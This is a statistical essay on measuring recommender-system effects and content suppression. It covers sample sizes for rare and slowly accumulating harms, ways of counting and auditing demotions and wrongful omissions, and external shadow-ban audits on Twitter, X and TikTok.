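Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest that recommenders could matter even though most measured effects are small, because the effects might be large for a few people or might build up slowly. Both possibilities are serious objections to treating null results as proof of safety.

A power calculation shows how easily an experiment can miss a rare effect. Suppose a changed feed worsens a mental health score by half a standard deviation in 1% of users and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 standard deviations. With two equal groups, the usual formula for the sample size is:

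people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the average effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Share of participants affected | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 63 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 628,000 |

When the affected share falls by a factor of 100, the required sample grows by a factor of 10,000. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers reduces the number needed. With such adjustments, Nyhan and colleagues could detect an average effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. At the same precision per participant, detecting an effect of 0.005 would take about 340,000 people, more than 14 times as many as they had.

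If only 1% of Nyhan and colleagues' participants had been susceptible, the effect on those people would have had to be 1.9 standard deviations to be detectable, enough to move someone from the middle of the scale to beyond 97% of people. Nyhan and colleagues also tested 272 effects in subgroups, defined for example by political ideology or digital literacy, and none was significant. This makes large effects in those subgroups less likely, but vulnerable people may be spread across them.

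Harm to 1% of a large platform's users can be hard to detect and still affect many people. Suppose a ranking raised the yearly risk of an eating disorder from 2% to 20% for 1% of users. The rate for all users would rise only from 2% to 2.18%, and a trial would need about 99,000 people per group to detect the change. Among the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020, there would be about 416,000 extra cases a year. A holdout the size of Twitter's, with 11.6 million users, would be large enough to detect such an effect, but the platform would still have to find out who became ill.

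A more practical solution is to recruit people who are likely to be vulnerable. If a screening survey produced a sample in which 10% were susceptible instead of 1%, the experiment in the table would need 6,300 people per group. Meta's question about body image might be a starting point for the survey. For ethical reasons, researchers would probably have to reduce these participants' exposure to harmful posts rather than increase it, and the two changes may not have equal and opposite effects.

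Researchers can also compare the share of people whose scores are very bad, meaning at least two standard deviations worse than the original average. If 1% of people got worse by two standard deviations, detecting this by comparing average scores would require about 39,000 people per group. Comparing the share with very bad scores would require about 17,000 per group, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

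The calculation shows that most experiments so far could not have found large rare effects, not that such effects exist. The objection is more convincing when some independent sign points to a vulnerable group, as in Meta's study, than when someone raises it only to dismiss an unwelcome null result.

### Effects that build up slowly

A short experiment can also miss an effect that accumulates. If a feed increased polarisation by 0.005 standard deviations a month, the total would be 0.015 after three months, too small for Nyhan and colleagues to detect reliably. After five years it would be 0.3. But if half the accumulated effect faded each month, the total would never exceed 0.01. To distinguish between these cases, researchers would need several surveys over a long period, including some after the feed returned to normal.

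Liu and colleagues defend their short sessions by noting that other experiments have changed political attitudes in much less time. The median exposure to persuasive material in the studies they reviewed was 101 seconds. This is a good answer to the claim that 23 minutes is too short to persuade anyone but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't address effects over months or years.

Stray, Baker and colleagues suspect that their six-month experiment captured the full effect on individuals, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That seems more plausible for habits such as time spent on an app than for a teenager's view of her body. Participants in such experiments have also often used the platform for years, so earlier exposure may already have had much of its effect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that responses differed by how long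 people had been on Facebook. This is slight evidence against an effect of earlier exposure, but old and new users could respond alike to a three-month change even if the preceding years had affected them differently.

An experiment on a few thousand people, however long, also can't show how creators would respond if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

### Asking users about their experiences

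Surveys of bad experiences can pick up problems that content labels miss. A post that Meta's screening tools did not flag may still upset someone, who can say so in a survey even if the post breaks no rule. Ranking changes also tend to shift people's answers about recent experiences on a platform more readily than their answers about broad attitudes.

Participants in the six-month experiment answered four questions about the previous two weeks, taken from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of good and bad experiences on social media. On average, those with alternative rankings rated their experience 0.038 standard deviations worse than the control group. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened experiences by 0.068, so whether it was an improvement depends on which outcome matters more.

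Stray, Baker and colleagues don't know why experiences got worse. News can be unpleasant, and some rankings may have replaced posts that people valued. Such surveys commonly have this weakness, because researchers can't tell which posts were responsible from an answer about the past two weeks. People also forget, and they differ on what counts as a bad experience.

Item-level ratings solve part of this problem by asking about one post at a time. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) collected the first ten tweets from the ranked and chronological timelines of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Participants rated the tweets from both timelines mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see more like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how it affected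 their view of each side.

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also made them angrier and left them with a worse view of their political opponents. Engagement data alone could not have shown these reactions. However, reactions reported straight after reading a tweet may not last, and people who have to rate about 20 tweets probably pay more attention to each than they would while scrolling, and may also get tired of answering.

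When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, the timeline became less angry and less partisan. This was mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The re-ranking could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get a different result.

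Stated preferences could be especially misleading for vulnerable users. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely want more posts about fasting. Researchers would learn more by asking how each post made her feel about her body than by asking whether she wanted to see it. If she answered repeatedly over several weeks, they could compare her reactions to different posts instead of comparing her with other teenagers. But the questions might make her think about her body more often.

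## Withheld content: what would count as a failure

People can rate only the posts they see, which are a tiny fraction of what a platform holds. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest, where people save and share images, has hundreds of billions of items. Suppose a much smaller platform has 10 million videos and shows a user 40 of them, withholding 99.9996% of the catalogue. If a faulty filter then buries 100,000 good videos, the user's feed still contains 40 videos, so the withheld share does not change.

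The denominator problem is that recommender systems leave nearly everything unshown whether they work well or badly, so a measure of failure has to identify the omissions that shouldn't have happened. The four main candidates for this measure are the number of restrictions a platform imposes, the share of those restrictions that were mistakes, the reach that authors lose, and the value that viewers lose.

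### Ranking, demotion, filtering and removal

An item can go unshown in four ways:

| Treatment | What the platform does | Who can still find the item |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | Gives other items higher scores | Anyone |
| Demotion | Lowers the item's score under a rule | Anyone, though fewer people come across it |
| Filtering | Keeps the item out of a feed or search results | People who have the link or visit the author's page |
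| Removal | Takes the item off the platform | Nobody |

Demotion is the hardest of these to define because, unlike deletion, it has to be judged against a position the post would otherwise have had, and a ranked feed has no natural position for any post. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, proposes a definition based on how the software works. Demotion is the step after relevance scoring, when Facebook, for example, lowers the scores of posts that look like spam or break other rules. If a clickbait rule halves a post's score from 0.8 to 0.4, the rule has demoted it. A post that scored 0.4 from the start has not been demoted, even though it ends up in the same place.

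This makes demotions countable, but a platform can also suppress a post without demoting it. Facebook introduced reactions such as "Angry" in 2016 and at first gave them more weight than a like. After finding that angry reactions correlated strongly with low-quality content and disinformation, it cut their weight to zero. Posts that relied on angry reactions lost reach, although no rule singled them out. Leerssen warns that a law covering only demotion might encourage platforms to move controversial measures into the relevance score.

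### Mistaken by whose standard?

Suppose a tenants' group posts a video on how to challenge an eviction, and a spam filter demotes it because it repeats a phone number. The group can say that the video follows the platform's rules and that the filter misapplied them. This is the author's standard, and it's the easiest to check because the rules are written down.

By the viewer's standard, demoting the video is a mistake only for people who would have been better off seeing it than what they saw instead. A homeowner probably loses nothing. The public's standard also includes consequences for people who never use the app, such as the children of a tenant who misses a deadline.

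The standards can conflict. A man may enjoy a false video about vaccines and resent missing it, while his neighbours benefit if fewer people see it. The standards can also apply where no rule is enforced. If a ranking model underrates every new video, viewers may miss good ones even though the platform has restricted nothing. Ranking a dull holiday video below more interesting ones is not a failure by any of the three standards.

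### Counting restrictions

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced the largest public count of restrictions. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a platform must send the affected user a statement of reasons when it restricts content that it considers illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty covers both removal and demotion, but not deceptive, high-volume commercial content. It doesn't apply to ordinary ranking or, it seems, to TikTok's spacing-out of similar videos, since those videos don't break a rule by being similar.

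Platforms also send these statements to a public database, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which counts about 3.7 billion from 365 platforms over 180 days. Most of them have little to do with social media feeds. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a site that summarises the data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the totals, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month. Demotion isn't among the three most common types of restriction.

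Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the 630 million statements that eight large social platforms submitted to the EU's transparency database for the second half of 2025. Pinterest submitted about two for each of its monthly users in the EU, and X about one for every 300 users. X submits only statements about illegal content, although its own transparency report lists 20.9 million actions against posts that broke its terms, so these rates don't show that Pinterest is 600 times as strict. YouTube reports taking 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contains only 170,000 of them.

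Even a complete count would be ambiguous. Suppose users upload a million items, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A classifier catches 80% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and the platform demotes everything it flags:

harmful items demoted = 0.80 × 10,000 = 8,000

benign items demoted = 0.02 × 990,000 = 19,800

The platform demotes 27,800 items, and about 71% of them are benign, which the count alone does not show.

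Now suppose the count rises to 29,300. At least three different changes could explain this:

| What changed | Harmful items demoted | Benign items demoted | Total demoted | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 8,000 | 19,800 | 27,800 | 2,000 |
| The classifier catches 95% of harmful items | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 | 500 |
| It wrongly flags 2.15% of benign items | 8,000 | 21,300 | 29,300 | 2,000 |
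| Users upload 1,875 more harmful items | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 | 2,375 |

The platform has improved its protection in the second row and overreached in the third. In the last row, its classifier is no better or worse than before, but more harmful items get through. Knowing how many demotions were mistakes would reveal the overreach, but it wouldn't distinguish better protection from a rise in harmful uploads, because the demotions in the second and last rows are identical. To tell those two apart, the platform also has to estimate how many harmful items it missed.

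Trujillo and colleagues found a much larger rise in the real data. Pinterest's rate of two statements per user is about four times what it was when the database was new. The researchers call the increase odd, and the number of statements can't explain it.

### How many restrictions were mistakes?

The classifier in the example sorts 97.8% of all items correctly and demotes only 2% of benign items, but 71% of its demotions are mistakes. All three figures are correct. An author who posts only benign videos may care most about the 2%, while someone judging a demotion that has already happened needs the 71%.

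Overall accuracy is the least useful of these measures, because if 1% of items break the rules, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. YouTube's report on its automated moderation of users' content gives an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 86%, and a recall (the share of violations it caught) of 0.15%. If the three figures describe the same videos, about 1.1% broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The recall is so low that YouTube may have defined it unusually. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. These are the platforms' own figures, and they depend on who decided which flags were correct.

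Appeals provide a more independent check. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither figure is the error rate for all restrictions, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

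In the worked example, 71% of the demotions are mistakes. Suppose users appeal the demotion of 10% of the benign items and 2% of the harmful ones. If reviewers decide every case correctly, they will reverse 1,980 of 2,140 decisions, or 93%. But if most people who posted benign items don't notice the demotion, and users appeal for only 1% of those items and 5% of the harmful ones, the same reviewers will reverse 198 of 598 decisions, or 33%.

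A better method is to have people review a random sample of the demoted items. The usual formula for the sample size is:

items needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the expected share of mistakes, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If p is 0.71, a margin of error of ±5 percentage points requires about 315 items, ±3 points about 875, and ±1 point about 7,900.

Missed items take more work to find because they are rare. The 972,200 items that the classifier does not flag include 2,000 harmful ones, or about 0.2%, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about two. Estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points would require reviewing about 7,900 items. Neither kind of review requires showing demoted posts in anyone's feed, so a platform could publish both error rates without new risk to its users. Reviewers' mistakes would still affect the results, as they do in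 audits with simulated accounts.

### Reach lost by authors

Mistakes vary in severity. Demoting a video that only the author's family would have watched is a smaller loss than demoting one that would have reached a million people. Reach lost is the number of people who would have seen the item without the restriction, minus the number who did.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites evidence that reducing a post's visibility can lower engagement with it, but the loss for a particular post is nearly impossible to determine. As Leerssen explains, success depends on earlier success, so nobody can tell how a post would have performed without the demotion. Comparing an author's demoted posts with her others gives only a rough estimate. If her ordinary videos average 1,000 views and her demoted ones 300, the comparison suggests a loss of 700 views per video. But the classifier may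 have picked out provocative videos that would have had 5,000 views, or weak ones that would have had 400.

Randomisation solves this problem for averages. A platform could demote a random half of the videos that its classifier flags and leave the other half alone. The difference in average reach between the halves would be the average effect of demotion, although the loss for any one author would remain unknown.

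Without such an experiment, researchers have to look for changes over time. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending some potentially harmful videos but leave them on the platform. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021) tracked how often people shared links to such videos on other platforms in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of videos that an earlier study had labelled as conspiracy content trended downward on both Twitter and Reddit. But a wider set of videos from channels specialising in conspiracies became more common on Reddit.

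YouTube didn't disclose which videos it had stopped recommending, so Buntain and colleagues had to rely on other researchers' lists. They also measured sharing rather than views, and other events in those months could have affected sharing. The study is reasonable evidence that a restriction on one platform can reduce an item's reach on others, but it can't show how much reach any video lost.

Total lost reach is also misleading. A feed has a limited number of places, so when one author loses views, others usually gain them. Correct demotions also reduce reach, as intended. Lost reach is therefore most useful for measuring how much authors lose when their content is demoted by mistake.

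### What took its place

For viewers, the gain and loss occur in the same feed:

viewer's loss = value of the withheld item − value of the item that replaced it

When a recommender system wrongly withholds a video, the viewer's loss depends on what the feed shows instead. Suppose a woman would have rated a withheld cooking video 7 out of 10. If the feed shows her another cooking video that she rates 6.8, she loses 0.2 points. If she rates the replacement 8, she is better off. The withheld video's author may still lose most of their audience, even though no viewer loses much.

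This difference can change how we judge the classifier in the worked example. Suppose each demoted item would otherwise have had 500 more views. The 19,800 mistaken demotions then affect 9.9 million views, and if viewers lose 0.2 points each time, they lose about 2 million points in total. The 8,000 correct demotions prevent 4 million views of harmful items. If each replacement is better for the viewer by 5 points, viewers gain 20 million points, about ten times what they lose, even though most of the demotions are mistakes.

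The calculation assumes that good substitutes exist, which is true for a recipe but not for the only local video on challenging an eviction. It also treats an average loss of 0.2 points the same whether everyone loses a little or a few people lose something important and everyone else loses nothing. Gains for viewers also don't compensate the people whose content is withheld.

Few studies record what users see in place of withheld content. Piccardi and colleagues advise researchers who remove posts with a browser extension to log what participants see instead. Buntain and colleagues argue that nobody can judge YouTube's change to its recommendations without knowing which videos it recommended instead.

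*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which a platform replaced personalised ranking with randomly drawn posts for 1% of its users. Exposure to toxic posts fell most among the users who had been most interested in them. But these users also lost the rest of their personalised feed, so any change in their behaviour could have come from seeing fewer toxic posts or from seeing posts that interested them less.

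### The missing outcome

Measuring what viewers lose requires their reactions, and they can't react to an item they weren't shown. If a spam filter wrongly hides a video about eviction, no tenant can like it or report that it helped, so the platform's log contains no evidence that the filter was wrong. When engineers train the next version on that log, the video is either missing or recorded as spam that attracted no interest, and the mistake carries over into the training data.

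Gudmundsson and colleagues, most of whom work at Pinterest, describe the same feedback loop in the ranking of new items and say that simple statistical corrections aren't enough. One common correction gives each reaction more weight if the item had little chance of appearing:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of being shown

Inverse propensity weighting counts a reaction 100 times if the item had a 1% chance of being shown. If the item had no chance of being shown, there are no reactions to weight. Demoted items may still get a few views, but these often come from the author's followers or people with a direct link, who may react differently from strangers.

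The remedy is random release, in which the platform picks some demoted items by lottery and lifts their demotion. Whenever one of these items would appear in someone's feed, a second lottery decides whether that person sees it or the item that would have replaced it. Comparing the two groups' reactions gives an estimate of how much viewers lose from the demotion. The platform can also add the results, correctly weighted, to its next training set.

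Smaller losses take more viewers to detect. With the formula used for the feed experiments, detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 viewers per group. But if the test uses only ten videos, the result will mostly reflect those ten, so the platform should spread the test over many items.

Reach is harder to estimate because a few items account for much of it. Suppose one demoted item in 1,000 would have gone viral and reached a million people. Those items would add an average of 1,000 views per demoted item, but a random sample of 875 has a 42% chance of containing none of them, which would make the estimate far too low. The usual margin of error wouldn't reflect this, because it would be calculated from a sample with no viral items.

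Random release also raises an ethical problem. In the worked example, 875 released items would include about 252 harmful ones. At 500 views each, the test would cause about 126,000 views of harmful material that the platform had already identified. Recommenders match items to users' interests, so a video promoting starvation diets would tend to reach users who linger on dieting videos, including some of the most vulnerable.

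The platform can avoid most of this harm by having people review the sample first and releasing only the items they consider benign. This is enough to measure wrongful omission, which doesn't require knowing how much viewers would have enjoyed the harmful items. If reviewers wrongly cleared 5% of the harmful items, about 13 would be released and receive about 6,500 views in total. Limiting each item's views and excluding children from the test would reduce the risk further. For suspected terrorist or child abuse material, review without release seems the only defensible option.

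If a platform refuses to release any withheld items, people keep missing the wrongly withheld ones that would have benefited them. But the case for release is weak when the platform hasn't yet done the safer review.

### The Nextdoor trials

A holdout also exposes some people to items that a filter would hide. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyses two such trials run by Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial covered 100,000 users, half of them in a control group that continued to see everything.

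The 2022 trial hid comments that a user had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. Many people had already seen a comment by the time someone reported it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid those that scored at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

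Neither trial detected a change in how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how many offensive posts they wrote. The only change detected was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments people viewed in the later trial. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that the filters had little effect on behaviour because they worked silently, not because they were too weak. They cite a Facebook study in which deleting comments and notifying the people who wrote them reduced later rule-breaking, while silent filtering did not.

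The treatment in the later trial may still have been weak, though. Offensive posts made up only about 0.06% of the posts that the control group viewed, so removing 95% of them changed the feed very little. The result is good evidence that such a filter won't drive users away, but weaker evidence that hiding hostile posts never affects behaviour.

The trials also didn't measure wrongful omission. The later one used the same toxicity score to choose which posts to hide and to classify posts as offensive. The 95% therefore shows that the filter hid the posts it was meant to hide, but doesn't show whether they should have been hidden. A neighbour's post that quoted an insult to complain about it might also have scored above 0.70.

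Nextdoor could investigate this with data it probably already has. The control group saw the posts that the filter would have hidden, so its reactions provide the outcomes that are usually missing. Reviewers could label a random sample of these posts, and the platform could check whether people thanked the authors or reported them. In the 2022 trial, users could switch the filter off for a given post, but did so less than 1% of the time. That is only weak evidence that they didn't miss the hidden comments, since people often leave default settings alone.

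### Pinterest's fresh-content holdout

Pinterest measures the value of new content with a holdout group that sees only items created before the experiment began, so older items take the place of new ones. Comparing this group with ordinary users would mix two effects, because ordinary users have both newer items and more items to choose from. Pinterest therefore removes an equal number of items at random from the comparison group's pool.

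Suppose there are 100 old items and 20 new ones. The holdout group can see only the 100 old items. The comparison group starts with 120 and loses 20 at random, leaving about 83 old items and 17 new ones. Both pools contain 100 items, so a difference in use reflects the value of the new items compared with the old ones they replace.

In 2025, access to new items increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe this as 5.3 times the gain for other sessions in North America, so the gain for those other sessions was about 3.5%. They also report that the gain in successful sessions in North America grew by 24% from 2024 to 2025. The 24% is relative to the 2024 gain, so a gain of 2.8% would have become about 3.5%.

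The holdout measures the average value of a whole class of content. To find out where individual items drop out, Pinterest tracks what share of new items survives each stage of selection. On the page that suggests related items, new items at one time reached the final ranking about as often as old ones, but most then ranked too low for users to see. In search, they dropped out earlier, at the stage that gathers candidates.

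The search team checked whether there were too few relevant new items. For a small sample of queries, it gathered far more new items than usual and scored them with a model that estimates relevance. Enough were relevant, so the system had been leaving out items that it should have considered. The check found omissions that were wrong by a stated standard without showing users anything extra, which is rare, although the standard was another model's prediction.

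Pinterest also gives new items a chance to prove themselves. It estimates how often people will engage with an item by combining a prediction with experience:

estimated rate = (α × N + e) ÷ (N + n)

Here α is the predicted rate, N is the prediction's weight, n is the item's number of appearances and e is its number of engagements. With a prediction of 2% and an N of 100, an item that gets three engagements from 50 appearances rises to 3.3%. An item that never appears stays at 2%, however good it is. To prevent this, the ranking gives items with few appearances a bonus that shrinks as they gain more.

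Together with other changes, Pinterest's bonus for new content increased views of that content by 350%. The number of providers whose content attracted more than a set share of engagement rose by 99% in a year, which suggests that the earlier system had held back many newcomers. But Pinterest removes items it considers low-quality or against its rules before it applies the bonus, so the extra exposure can't show which of them it removed by mistake.

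## Detecting suppression from outside the platform

Nextdoor and Pinterest could run their trials because they control what their users see. Researchers, journalists and creators outside a platform have to infer suppression from what is publicly visible. They usually look for shadow bans, which reduce the visibility of a post or account without telling the user.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey on how people decide that a platform has shadow-banned them. The most common evidence was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by a visibility check from a second account (42%). Academic audits use more careful versions of both methods.

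### What outsiders can see

Suppose a creator's videos usually get 10,000 views and her latest gets 3,000. The platform may have demoted it, or the first viewers may have skipped it, causing ordinary ranking to stop recommending it. An outsider can't tell which happened from the view count alone.

Views per follower, a common measure of reach, makes large and small accounts easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether low reach comes from suppression or something else. An account whose followers rarely open the app can have a low figure even if the platform treats it like any other. The measure is especially rough on TikTok, where most views come from the For You feed and many viewers don't follow the creator.

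The counts a platform supplies can also be wrong. *Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025) left out view counts because TikTok's data included posts with likes but no views.

If a search for an account's exact name doesn't find it, the account has lost some visibility. But the search doesn't show whether a rule, a spam filter or a bug was responsible, and the account's audience may have contributed, for instance by reporting it. An account that appears normally in search may still have its posts demoted in feeds.

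A comparison group can rule out some explanations. In January 2026, after a US-led investor group took over TikTok's American business, users accused the app of suppressing videos about immigration raids and Jeffrey Epstein. Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues examined the claim in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*. According to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), they analysed more than 100,000 videos and compared political topics with subjects such as recipes and the Oscars. Posts on all these topics fell almost to zero around the time of a data centre outage. If the researchers had looked only at political posts, the fall could easily have looked like censorship.

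This is good evidence against sudden, large-scale suppression of those topics. The researchers acknowledge that TikTok could still have shadow-banned a small number of posts without visibly affecting the overall trend.

### Accounts that disappear from search

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, counted a Twitter account as shadow-banned if it had at least one of three restrictions:

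- Under a suggestion ban, the account never appears among the suggestions people see as they type a search.
- Under a search ban, it doesn't appear in the results even for its exact name.
- Under a ghost ban, other users see a notice that the tweet is unavailable instead of the account's tweet.

In April 2020, researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles for bans, starting from four groups of accounts and adding others they had interacted with. In the networks around randomly chosen accounts, 2.34% of profiles had a ban, compared with 0.50% in those around French members of parliament.

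Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* describes a case in which Twitter's search box stopped suggesting the names of prominent Republicans. Twitter blamed a bug, which it said had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum.

Le Merrer and colleagues tested whether a bug that gave every account the same 2.34% chance of a ban could explain their data. In one network of 703 accounts, such a bug would affect about 16, but about 319 had bans. The probability of the bug producing that many bans is around 10⁻³¹⁵. Accounts with a banned neighbour were also nearly four times as likely as average to have a ban.

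These results rule out a bug that affects accounts independently, but not one that affects similar accounts together. A fault in a filter for one language, for example, could affect hundreds of people who talk to each other. The clusters therefore don't show that the bans were deliberate.

Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, used a broader definition of shadow banning that includes hiding an account's replies behind a "show more replies" button. They checked about 25,000 American accounts at several points in 2020 and 2021. Shadow bans were relatively rare. They were more common among accounts that behaved like bots and less common among verified or older accounts.

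*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), an earlier summary of the project, reports that 6.2% of 41,092 accounts had a ban at least once. That is more than twice the rate Le Merrer and colleagues found, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the project used a broader definition of a ban and checked accounts repeatedly, which catches more temporary bans. If each check found bans on a new random 2% of accounts, two checks would catch about 4% and six would catch about 11%.

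The kind of ban a study tests can also affect whether Twitter appears to penalise political discussion. In the 2021 summary, accounts that discussed politics more were more likely to have their replies hidden, but less likely to be missing from search suggestions.

A later poster by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, reports that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM triggered bans in 2020 but not in 2021. The team had a new audit in progress in April 2025, but its published results predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, so they are weak evidence about X today.

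### Views per follower on X

Search tests can't detect demotion in a feed. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) looked for any reduction in visibility by dividing each tweet's views by its author's followers. It used tweets about military aid to Ukraine from late 2022 and early 2023, and tweets about the 2024 US election.

The clearest pattern was that tweets linking to news outlets got fewer views per follower than tweets without links. In the Ukraine data, the median was 0.033 for tweets with news links and 0.246 for those without links. In the election data, the medians were 0.012 and 0.056. The political leaning and reliability of the linked sources made much less difference.

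Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm systematically penalises links. That is plausible, but ordinary ranking could have a similar effect. Someone who opens a link leaves the feed and may be less likely to like or reply, and X's ranking predicts those responses. Accounts that post many links may also differ from other accounts. One of the accounts that featured most prominently in the low-visibility group posted 38 tweets a day, 97.5% of them with links. Comparing the same account's tweets with and without links would be more convincing.

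Galeazzi and colleagues also compared the Russian state-backed outlet RT, which had a median of 0.007 views per follower, with the Kyiv Independent, which had 0.084. Users who saw the two outlets' tweets retweeted them at similar rates, and they take this as strong support for suppression of RT. However, more of RT's followers may have been inactive, or may have lived in countries that restrict it. The comparison includes hundreds of tweets but only one account on each side, so it can't separate the effect of political treatment from that of other differences between the outlets.

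In comparisons of larger groups using one average per account, there was no significant difference between supporters and opponents of military aid, or between supporters and opponents of Donald Trump.

### The same TikTok data with and without a gap

Ibrahim and Girmay showed how much findings can depend on whether researchers compare accounts or individual observations. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public view, like, comment, share and save counts of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour, producing 556,946 observations. The videos came from 67 accounts, with between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, that took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement (ICE), Trump, or Israel and Palestine.

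Three language models voted on which videos were about these topics. The researchers assigned each account to a side by its publicly expressed position, so a model's misreading of one video could not move it to the other side. They measured reach as:

reach = 1,000 × views ÷ followers

In the pooled hourly observations, pro-Israel accounts had greater reach than pro-Palestine accounts (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴⁶). The p-value for the gap between pro-Trump and anti-Trump accounts was even smaller. By the usual standards, these p-values would be overwhelming evidence that TikTok's users saw less from one side.

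They then took the highest reach recorded for each video and used the median of an account's videos as its single value. To compare the sides, they used Cliff's δ (delta):

δ = share of pairs in which side A's account is higher − share in which side B's is higher

δ compares every account on side A with every account on side B. A δ of 0 means neither side tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 means every account on side A scores higher than every account on side B. In the table, side A is pro-ICE, pro-Trump or pro-Israel, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

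| Topic | Accounts (A/B) | δ for reach | δ for engagement per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 6/5 | 0.07 (−0.67 to 0.73) | −0.13 (−0.80 to 0.60) |
| Trump | 17/14 | 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.49) | −0.51 (−0.82 to −0.15) |
| Israel/Palestine | 13/12 | 0.06 (−0.41 to 0.51) | −0.64 (−0.94 to −0.26) |

None of the differences in reach was significant. A δ of 0.08 means the pro-Trump account had greater reach in about 54% of pairs, close to an even split.

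### Why 556,946 observations can be worth 134

The pooled test treats every hourly reading as new evidence about the two sides. But a video with 50,000 views at noon will probably have a similar number at one o'clock, so the second reading adds very little. Statisticians call the mistake of counting such readings as independent pseudoreplication. The design effect measures how much it exaggerates the sample size:

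design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of observations ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of observations in each group of related observations. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if observations in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical.

The TikTok data contain about 8,300 observations per account. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect would be about 4,157, and the 556,946 observations would carry as much information as 134 independent ones. The number of equivalent independent observations would be about 670 if ρ were 0.1 and about 74 if it were 0.9. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that every account has the same number of observations.

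Researchers need more accounts, because more frequent readings would hardly help. With 67 accounts and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 67 ÷ 0.5, or 134, even if they record the counts every second.

Ibrahim and Girmay calculated a correlation of 0.98 between readings of the same video. Their 173,050 readings of on-topic videos therefore carried about as much information as 960 independent readings, barely more than the number of videos (940). Even 960 overstates the evidence about the two sides, because videos from the same account also tend to resemble each other.

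Randomly reassigning accounts to political sides 3,000 times showed how often the pooled test raises a false alarm, since random assignment should remove any real effect of political position. The pooled test still found a significant gap in 95% of the reassignments, while the account-level test found one in about 4%, close to the intended 5%.

### Size, age and language

Pooling explains why the gap looked so certain, but not why one side seemed to be ahead. That side seemed to be ahead partly because reach per follower tends to be lower for larger accounts. On the Trump topic, an account with ten times as many followers would typically get only about 5.4 times as many views, so its reach per follower would be 46% lower.

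Among TikTok accounts posting about Israel and Palestine, follower count had almost no relationship with views. The median pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel account. If both got the same number of views, the pro-Palestine account would have 28% as many views per follower, even if TikTok treated them identically.

The videos also differed in age when the researchers first recorded them. The median pro-Israel video was 128 hours old, while the median pro-Palestine video was less than an hour old and had had little time to collect views. There was still no significant gap between accounts when the comparison was limited to videos first recorded within a day of posting, but the remaining sample was small.

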